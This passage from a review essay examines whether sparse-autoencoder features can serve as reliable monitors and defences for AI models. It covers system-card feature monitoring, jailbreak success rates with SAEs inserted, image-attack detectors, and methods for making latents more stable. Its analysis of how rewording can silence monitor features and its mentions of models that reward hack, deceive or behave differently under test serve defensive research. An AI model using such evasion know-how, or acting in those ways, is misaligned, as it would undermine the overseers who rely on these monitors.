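The agents used what the tools reported, which sometimes led them to the right answer and sometimes misled them or left out what mattered. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. An active latent for "minimum and maximum" fits the correct explanation of the coding error, but we'd also expect it to be active if the names had nothing to do with the mistake.

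This test is more relevant to what auditors conclude from their findings. If a deception latent is active while a model writes a false report, that alone is weak evidence that an intention to deceive produced the report. The test doesn't measure whether a monitor would work, since a monitor can flag a behaviour without identifying its cause.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training and on its awareness of being tested. A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, so in some experiments the researchers inhibited representations of this awareness and examined how the model behaved in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave.

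Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 came closer to monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the model's system card, an automated system identified SAE features for reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly), deception, awareness of being tested and distress, then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, places the SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

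Because this system sampled transcripts, it could tolerate some missed cases. If a model hacks its rewards thousands of times during training, a feature active on a minority of those transcripts will probably still reveal the problem. The same feature would be much less useful for stopping a single act of sabotage. Feature labels also need to be checked on cases where the model does what they describe, since the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested were mostly inactive when the model lied.

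In a blog post about their negative result, Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic often uses tools like the ones they tested to support claims in system cards about what a model believed, for instance that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. Such claims can be valuable even if they don't predict what an edit would do. The behaviour in system cards also tends to be more sophisticated than a coding error, and the model may represent it more clearly. But these claims often imply a cause. For example, if a model bypassed its permissions because it thought this was legitimate, that is reassuring only if it wouldn't have done so otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues would treat such causal claims as only suggestive unless an experiment confirms them.

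They also note that most of the case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript. Without one, a reader can't tell how much the activations added. The comparison would be useful for monitors too, because a low-compute text classifier might already catch whatever an SAE feature catches.

There is some evidence that activations can add information about a model's awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs of this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never said it suspected a test. This wasn't an SAE result, although the researchers found that the autoencoder's descriptions generally agreed strongly with SAE features.

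The same experiments show why it would be hard to test whether such a signal withstands rewording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. They took the falls as a sign that the measurement works, since a realistic prompt should make a model less suspicious. But the measurement would also fall if an edit hid the signal while the model remained suspicious. As with lies, researchers would need separate evidence of what the model believes.

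Inhibiting a representation inside the model shows how the model behaves without it, but not whether someone could keep a feature inactive by choosing the right words. It is unclear whether any developer's system card includes a test for this.

### Live monitors

Some tools that work well in an audit are too slow for a live monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so they consider it impractical to run on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. They think SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute to run on every token.

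Operators can learn from a live monitor what it costs and whether people find it useful. They can also measure how often it raises false alarms by checking the cases it flags. Missed cases are harder to count, since nobody looks at them unless the operator checks a sample of the texts the monitor let through. Even a large sample of ordinary traffic may contain nothing from a person who tried many wordings to find one that gets past the monitor.

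The best-known SAE monitor in commercial use screens for personal data. The only detailed account of it comes from its makers, the interpretability company Goodfire and its client Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that checks messages to Rakuten's AI agents for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, so that Rakuten can remove them before further processing. The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and uses an SAE with 32,768 latents to classify each token.

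For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detector on synthetic messages, although it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. On the real messages, the SAE version caught more personal data than detectors that read the activations directly. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the conflicting results, including its relatively small SAE, a larger difference between training and real data, and the large share of Japanese text. Its SAE detector had no advantage when the text was entirely in English.

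For these detectors, Goodfire used decision trees, which are nonlinear and split the data on one input number at a time. This suits latents better than the entries of an activation, which have no particular meaning on their own. But Goodfire also tried logistic regression and probes that learn which tokens to read, and the SAE version still did best. This is reasonable evidence that SAE latents can be useful on unfamiliar data, though it would be stronger if a group without a commercial interest repeated the comparison.

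Goodfire estimates that its SAE detector is 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable performance. It acknowledges that a detector that reads the same small model's activations without an SAE saves about as much. A smaller language model that Goodfire trained for the task matched the SAE detector at finding the exact extent of each piece of personal data, and beat it when a partial match was enough. Probes also have the advantage that a company can add new ones to a model it is already running without affecting the existing ones.

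Goodfire tested how the detector handled unfamiliar messages, different languages and mislabelled training data, but did not test it against attacks. Most people who type their address into a chat aren't trying to hide it from a detector, so Rakuten's decision to use this one is evidence only that it was good enough for cooperative users.

Another recent monitor tracks the topic of an answer as a model writes it, so that a company's billing assistant, for instance, doesn't drift into legal advice. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained detectors to assign each token to one of seven business topics. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and read SAE latents from ten layers. They trained the detectors on 10,000 conversations written by another model, but the detectors also worked on Gemma's own answers. When the researchers chose the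 latents for each token or chose them using topic labels, the detectors assigned 90–98% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

Choosing latents by their total activity was much less reliable. For one detector on the larger model, it lowered the F1 score on the synthetic conversations from 96.4% to 87.4%. On Gemma's own answers, the share of tokens assigned to a requested topic fell from 95% to 69%. Strong activity therefore didn't make a latent useful, and the scores on the synthetic conversations understated the problem.

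Detectors that read raw activations were about as accurate as those that read SAE latents, and sometimes more accurate. The SAE's benefit was smaller detectors, because 150 chosen latents per layer make a much shorter input than the full activations. On the larger model, the SAE detectors had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while those for raw activations had 7.6 to 20.7 million. The difference shrinks after including the 3.84 million SAE parameters needed to compute the chosen latents. Detectors that used different latents for each token were larger than the ones that read raw activations.

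Mallagundla and Patel also edited the answers by adding jokes or small talk, removing a topic or changing the order of the topics. The average F1 score never fell by more than 5 points, so these monitors tolerate a good deal of ordinary variation. But some changes within that average were larger. For one detector on the smaller model, added small talk cut the share of "general news" labels that were correct from 84% to 61%. The detectors have no label for text outside the seven topics, so only lower confidence can signal such text. One type of detector was about as confident on the added passages as on the rest of the answer, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 for telling them apart.

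The researchers didn't test the edits on the detectors that read raw activations, so the results don't show whether the SAE made the monitors more robust. They also didn't choose the added passages for their effect on the detector, which an attacker would do.

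## Sparse autoencoders as a defence, and attempts to steady their features

A monitor reads a model's latents without changing the model. An SAE can also be inserted into the model, so that at one layer its reconstruction ĥ replaces each activation h and the later layers compute the answer from ĥ. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and jailbreaks then succeeded much less often. This seems at first to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a single token, found by search, can silence a strong latent.

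### Jailbreaks against a model with an SAE inside

Saiyed and colleagues didn't retrain the models. They tested each one on about 218 harmful requests with two attacks, one that uses the model's gradients and one that doesn't. Both search for text that makes the model comply when appended to the request. With the SAE in place, the median success rate over the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for the gradient attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the gradient-free one.

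The paper is inconsistent about whether the attackers knew about the SAE, which matters here. The main text describes these figures as results of adaptive attacks, found by searching against the protected model itself, but a figure caption attributes them to transferred attacks, found on the unprotected model.

The success rates for each model in the appendix show that the headline figures are for adaptive attacks. For the gradient-free attack on protected models, the median is exactly the reported 9.7% with adaptive attacks and 10.15% with transferred ones. For the gradient attack, the median is 20.0% with adaptive attacks and 13.85% with transferred ones, compared with the reported 19.05%. The figures still differ slightly, as the appendix also gives a median of 53.2% for the unprotected models instead of 55.0%.

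The table shows how often the gradient attack succeeded on each model.

| Model | Unprotected (%) | With SAE, transferred attack (%) | With SAE, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

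The adaptive attack should do at least as well as the transferred one, since the attacker could reuse the transferred text. On both Llama models it did worse, so the search must have missed texts that work. On the protected Llama 8B, harmful requests with nothing added succeeded 26.1% of the time, more than either attack achieved. If an attacker used whichever of the three approaches worked best on each model, the median success rate would be 25.0%. That is still less than half the rate on unprotected models, so the SAE seems to hinder the attacker, though by less than the headline result suggests.

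The gradient-free result is weaker evidence because, on the unprotected models, this attack usually did worse than plain harmful requests, which had a median success rate of 25.6%.

Saiyed and colleagues think the SAE restricts the changes an attack can make to the activations, rather than merely making useful gradients harder to find. But they also found that the search got stuck more easily. On Llama 8B, the average cosine similarity between one step's gradient and the next rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the search ended 31% further from its goal, as measured by its loss. The Llama results in the table show that the search got stuck even though successful texts still existed.

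They also tripled the length of the search for 50 requests on two models. The longer search did not make attacks found on the unprotected models work any better against the protected ones. But attacks found on the protected Llama 8B succeeded against the unprotected version 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the extra steps did help the search. They don't report how often attacks from the longer search succeeded against the protected model itself, which a defender would most want to know.

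Sparser codes blocked more attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks transferred from the unprotected model succeeded 0.9% of the time with 11 active latents, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. The choice of layer mattered even more. An SAE at layer 5 cut the success rate of transferred attacks to 0.9%, while one at layer 35 cut it only to 51.4%. Saiyed and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons with adaptive attacks. On the same model, the adaptive attack had succeeded about four times as often as the transferred one, so adaptive attacks would probably succeed more than 0.9% of the time.

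### What the defence costs the model

A sparser code also leaves out more of the activation. An attack could then fail because the SAE removed something the attack depended on, or because it removed something the model needs to answer any question well. Saiyed and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, since they don't report how the protected models performed on ordinary tasks.

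Their only measure of normal behaviour is how often plain harmful requests succeed. With the SAE, this rate fell in five of the six models, most sharply in Gemma 2 9B, from 29.6% to 1.8%. Such a fall could occur because a model refused more often or because it could no longer write coherent instructions. In Llama 8B the rate rose from 18.8% to 26.1%, so the SAE made that model somewhat less safe when nobody was attacking it.

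In a test with 1,500 ready-made jailbreaks, the average success rate was 96.0% without the SAE and 96.9% with it, counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. So the models didn't refuse more often with the SAE. One classifier rated fewer of their answers harmful (16.0%, down from 23.2%), and another showed a fall from 44.8% to 41.4%, which is small enough to be chance. These results fit the explanation that the answers became less useful, but they don't prove it.

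Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured the effect of replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions on ordinary web text. When they rebuilt the activations of Llama 3 8B from 64 latents at a time, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 18.1% of cases with the SAE at layer 16, 46.6% at layer 24 and 67.0% at layer 30. The damage was much smaller in two other models, with average prediction loss rising from 7.19 to 7.39 bits in GPT-2 Small and from 5.94 to 6.41 bits in Gemma 2B.

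These figures don't carry over directly to the jailbreak experiments, which used other SAEs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept the 64 largest latents regardless of the rule each SAE had learned in training, which may have made the reconstructions worse. But the figures show that the damage can be severe, and a developer would have to measure it before relying on this defence.

### Why a good defence can be a poor monitor

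The jailbreak experiments test whether the model produces something harmful, while Li and colleagues' attacks test whether a latent gives the same reading when someone rewords the text. Both groups used SAEs for Gemma 2 from the public Gemma Scope collection, so SAEs of the same kind did fairly well on the first test and badly on the second.

A low jailbreak rate is no evidence that the latents can be trusted, because the defence can succeed when the monitor fails. Suppose a request for help with a weapon activates a weapons latent at 3.0, and some added text lowers the activation to zero. An alarm on that latent misses the request. But if the SAE is inside the model, the later layers receive a reconstruction without the weapons direction, and the model may answer a vaguer, harmless question instead. The monitor can also work when the defence fails, if the latent stays at 3.0 and the model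 still writes the instructions.

Monitoring an SAE's latents and making the model work from its reconstruction might be more effective together than apart. Normally the model computes its answer from the full activation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so an attacker can hide a request from the monitor without hiding it from the model. If the model had to work from the reconstruction, an attacker who silenced a latent would also remove its contribution to later layers. Evading the monitor might then ruin the attack, unless other latents carried the same content. Saiyed and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't monitor any latents. It would also be a poor way to protect a monitor if using the reconstruction made the model much worse.

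Nor does an SAE always remove the effect of an attack, as the earlier experiment with the image model CLIP showed.

### Detecting manipulated images

An SAE might help to recognise an attack rather than block it. Saiyed and colleagues compared the most active latents on the texts their attacks had produced. The Jaccard overlap was 0.36 between attack texts and 0.09 between attack texts and random text. They interpret this as different attacks converging on a shared set of latents. Their appendix weakens that interpretation, because random texts overlapped with one another by 0.33, almost as much as attack texts did. But a detector only needs attack texts to differ from ordinary ones, and the overlap of 0.09 suggests that they do.

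*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) develops such a detector to protect a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. An attacker can slightly change an image's pixels so that the model describes something that isn't there.

The researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, and trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at several points in it. To build the detector, they:

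1. ran 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model and gave each latent a score for each image, which was higher if the latent was strongly active somewhere or active in many places;
2. kept the 256 latents whose average score rose most between clean and attacked images;
3. counted how many of the 256 were active at each image token and averaged the counts over the image;
4. set the cutoff so that only 2% of another 100 clean images would exceed it.

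They compared this detector with one that directly checks whether an image's activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones. Each detector also had a version that combined three layers. The table gives the average F1 score over three attacks, first on the kind of images used to build the detector and then on other kinds, such as medical images for a detector built on everyday pictures.

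| Detector | Same kind of images | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| Latents, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| Activations, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 |
| Activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 |

Latents had no advantage over activations on familiar images when both detectors used three layers, but they were clearly better on unfamiliar ones. Defenders of SAE probes had hoped for this result in language models but mostly didn't get it. However, this was a less demanding test of the SAE than the language-model comparisons, because distance from two averages is a crude way to use activations and the researchers didn't train a linear probe.

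Much of the difference also came from false alarms. On other kinds of images, the three-layer activation detector still caught 99.9% of the attacked ones. But in one test, when it was moved from medical to everyday images, it also flagged about 95 of the 100 clean ones. The activations may no longer have separated attacked images from clean ones, or the old cutoff may just have been in the wrong place. An AUROC would have shown which. The SAE detector flagged about 10 of the 100 clean images in the same test and 22 in its worst one, so it also missed its 2% false-alarm target.

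The researchers also tested the detector on an attack it hadn't seen. When they chose the latents using an older attack and tested them on a newer one, the share of attacked images detected at a late layer fell from 95% to 35% on one dataset. An early layer detected 91%, and the three layers together detected 99%. The researchers suggest that different attacks leave similar traces in fine texture, which early layers represent, but shift the overall content in different ways.

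All three attacks in these experiments were existing methods for fooling vision-language models, and the researchers didn't tune any of them to keep the detector's 256 latents inactive. The results therefore measure how well the detector catches attackers who don't know about it.

The detector also differs from a monitor for weapons or deception because it has to detect that someone altered the image, rather than identify what the image contains. A latent that reacts to tiny changes helps detect alterations but makes identifying content less reliable, so these results may partly reflect the same sensitivity that makes single-feature alarms fragile.

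### Limiting how fast the latents can change

Some researchers have tried to make the latents themselves steadier. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective that the SAE minimises in training to

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i |z_i| + λ₂‖z‖².

Unlike the usual objective, this one has a separate weight w_i for each latent in the penalty. It also adds a third term, which steadies the code by penalising the squares of the latents.

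Suppose two latents have nearly the same decoder direction and must contribute a total of 4 between them. The ordinary penalty is the same whether one latent supplies all 4 or each supplies 2, so a tiny shift in the activation can move the whole value from one latent to the other, which would switch off an alarm on the first. Adding a penalty on the sum of squares favours an equal split, because that sum is 8 when the latents share equally and 16 when one supplies everything. A small shift in the activation then changes the shares only slightly.

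Chaudhry and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the best code can change. If z₁ and z₂ minimise the objective for the activations h₁ and h₂, with the decoder and the weights w_i held fixed, then

‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (2√(2λ₂)).

A map with a limit of this kind is called Lipschitz. For the proof, write Δz and Δh for the two differences. Each code satisfies the conditions for a minimum, and subtracting one set of conditions from the other gives

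‖W_dec Δz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖ ‖W_dec Δz‖.

The weighted penalty is convex, so it can only bring the two codes closer together and drops out of the inequality. With t = ‖W_dec Δz‖, this gives 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖t − t². The right side is at most ‖Δh‖²/4 for every t, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The guarantee is weak at the setting Chaudhry and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B. With λ₂ = 0.0001, the code can change by up to 35 times the length of the shift. They scaled every activation to length 1, so a code built from nearly orthogonal directions also has a length of about 1. Under the theorem, a shift of 0.1 could therefore change the code by 3.5, which is more than enough to replace it. A latent with a value of 0.5 is certain to stay active only under shifts shorter than about 0.014. Cutting the factor from 35 to 1 would require a λ₂ 1,250 times as large, and they warn that too large a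 value makes the codes dense and hard to interpret.

The theorem also describes the ideal code, which is the exact solution to the minimisation for each activation, but a trained SAE computes its code in one step with its encoder. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a steadier ideal code is easier for an encoder to learn. This is plausible, but it doesn't extend the theorem's guarantee to the encoder. For any SAE with a ReLU encoder, a developer could get a guarantee that does cover the encoder by calculating the most that W_enc can stretch a shift in the activation.

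The weights w_i could heavily penalise rarely active latents that a monitor needs. The SAE keeps a running average of each latent's value and compares it with the average for the most active 5% of latents. The less active a latent has been, the heavier its penalty, up to ten times the normal one when its average falls to a hundredth of the reference value. The reweighting is meant to remove noise, and it begins only after an initial period so that useful latents have time to form. But a bioweapons latent would be inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so it could easily receive the heaviest penalty.

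The main practical benefit was fewer dead latents. With about 128 active latents per token on Llama 3.1 8B, 39.3% of the new SAE's latents were dead, compared with 80.3% for a TopK SAE. The comparison slightly favours the new SAE, because the researchers trained the TopK SAE without the steps developers normally use to keep latents alive. But the new SAE reconstructed the activations less well, accounting for 46.9% of the variance, compared with 65.6% for the TopK SAE. With about 32 active latents per token, the new SAE accounted for 19.9% and the TopK SAE for 50.5%.

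Chaudhry and colleagues describe their evaluation as focused on geometric and statistical properties. Their main experiments include neither adversarial inputs nor a monitoring task, so it is an open question whether the change makes a latent harder to switch off with a few words.

### Certifying average behaviour

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave the SAE unchanged and try to establish when it can be trusted. Their certificate applies to average performance over many texts, not to individual inputs. It tests whether a model running on SAE reconstructions still predicts text well enough to put a useful limit on the original model's average loss.

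They first run a set of calibration texts through the model and collect every latent that is among the 64 most active at any point. This collection is the pool. They then take fresh texts and measure three quantities: the average loss L of the model when it runs on reconstructions that use only latents from the pool, the average difference ε that full SAE reconstruction makes to the model's loss, and the share η of texts that need a latent from outside the pool. The original model's average loss is then at most

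L + ε + Δη,

where Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The final certificate adds an allowance for having measured these quantities on a finite sample.

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the sum was 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits, and the allowance for 10,000 texts raised it to 7.9. The certificate is informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that guesses every token at random. At layer 16 the sum was 17.05 bits even before the allowance, so more data could not have produced an informative certificate there.

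This is a low standard. The SAE at layer 20 can meet it with enough data, even though its reconstruction changes the model's most likely next token nearly two-thirds of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say explicitly that they are not certifying what individual features mean, so a certificate could be excellent even if a latent labelled "deception" responded to something else.

An average is also a poor guide to attacks. If one text in a million is an attack, the SAE could fail on all of them and change the average loss by less than 0.00002 bits. The certificate also assumes that texts are drawn at random from the calibration source, and an attacker doesn't choose texts that way.

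One part of the method applies to single inputs. A program could check whether a text activates a latent outside the pool and, if so, flag the text as unusual. In the layer-30 SAE, however, the pool contained 130,700 of the 131,072 latents, so an attack that silenced one latent in the pool and activated another would not trigger a warning.

The main experiments use ordinary web text, with no attacker or monitor. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested how the certificate responds to corrupted inputs, but corrupting inputs differs from searching for the most damaging change.

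### Latents trained on chosen concepts

The remaining repair changes how latents are labelled. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves some latents for concepts chosen beforehand, such as "beard" or "eyes", instead of naming them after training. It does this for image classifiers, not language models.

Training has four steps. First, a vision-language model labels each training image for the presence of each concept, and a second model marks where the concept is. Next, an encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the classifier's activations. With that encoder fixed, a decoder learns to rebuild as much of the activation as it can from the concepts alone. Finally, free latents learn to rebuild what the concepts leave out, with a sparsity penalty and no labels, as in an ordinary SAE.

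Training latents on a concept's location as well as its presence makes it harder for them to rely on the background. Ding and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces by comparing the concept latents' reconstruction errors on the background and the face. At an early layer, the error was 1.47 times as large on the background, which indicates that the latents mostly represented the face. An earlier method trained only on the presence of concepts had about the same error on both.

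This should help with wrong labels, like those of the deception features that stayed inactive while a model lied. It does less to reduce fragility, since nothing in the training objective requires a concept's score to stay the same when the input changes slightly. Ding and colleagues describe the encoder as computing each score the same way a linear probe does, so we might expect it to be about as robust to attack as a probe.

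This is the only one of the three repairs with adversarial inputs as a central part of its evaluation. Ding and colleagues tested how far attacks distorted the concept scores and whether the scores could reveal attacked images, which is loosely a monitoring task. They treat a score near the middle of the range as a sign that the classifier is unsure, so an image with many such scores looks suspicious. An attacker who knew this could look for changes that produce wrong scores far from the middle of the range.

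To use the method on a language model, a developer would need similar labels for text. Another model could perhaps provide them by marking the passages that make a request harmful. The method doesn't help in cases where such labels are unavailable, which are the cases where Marks expected interpretability to be most useful.
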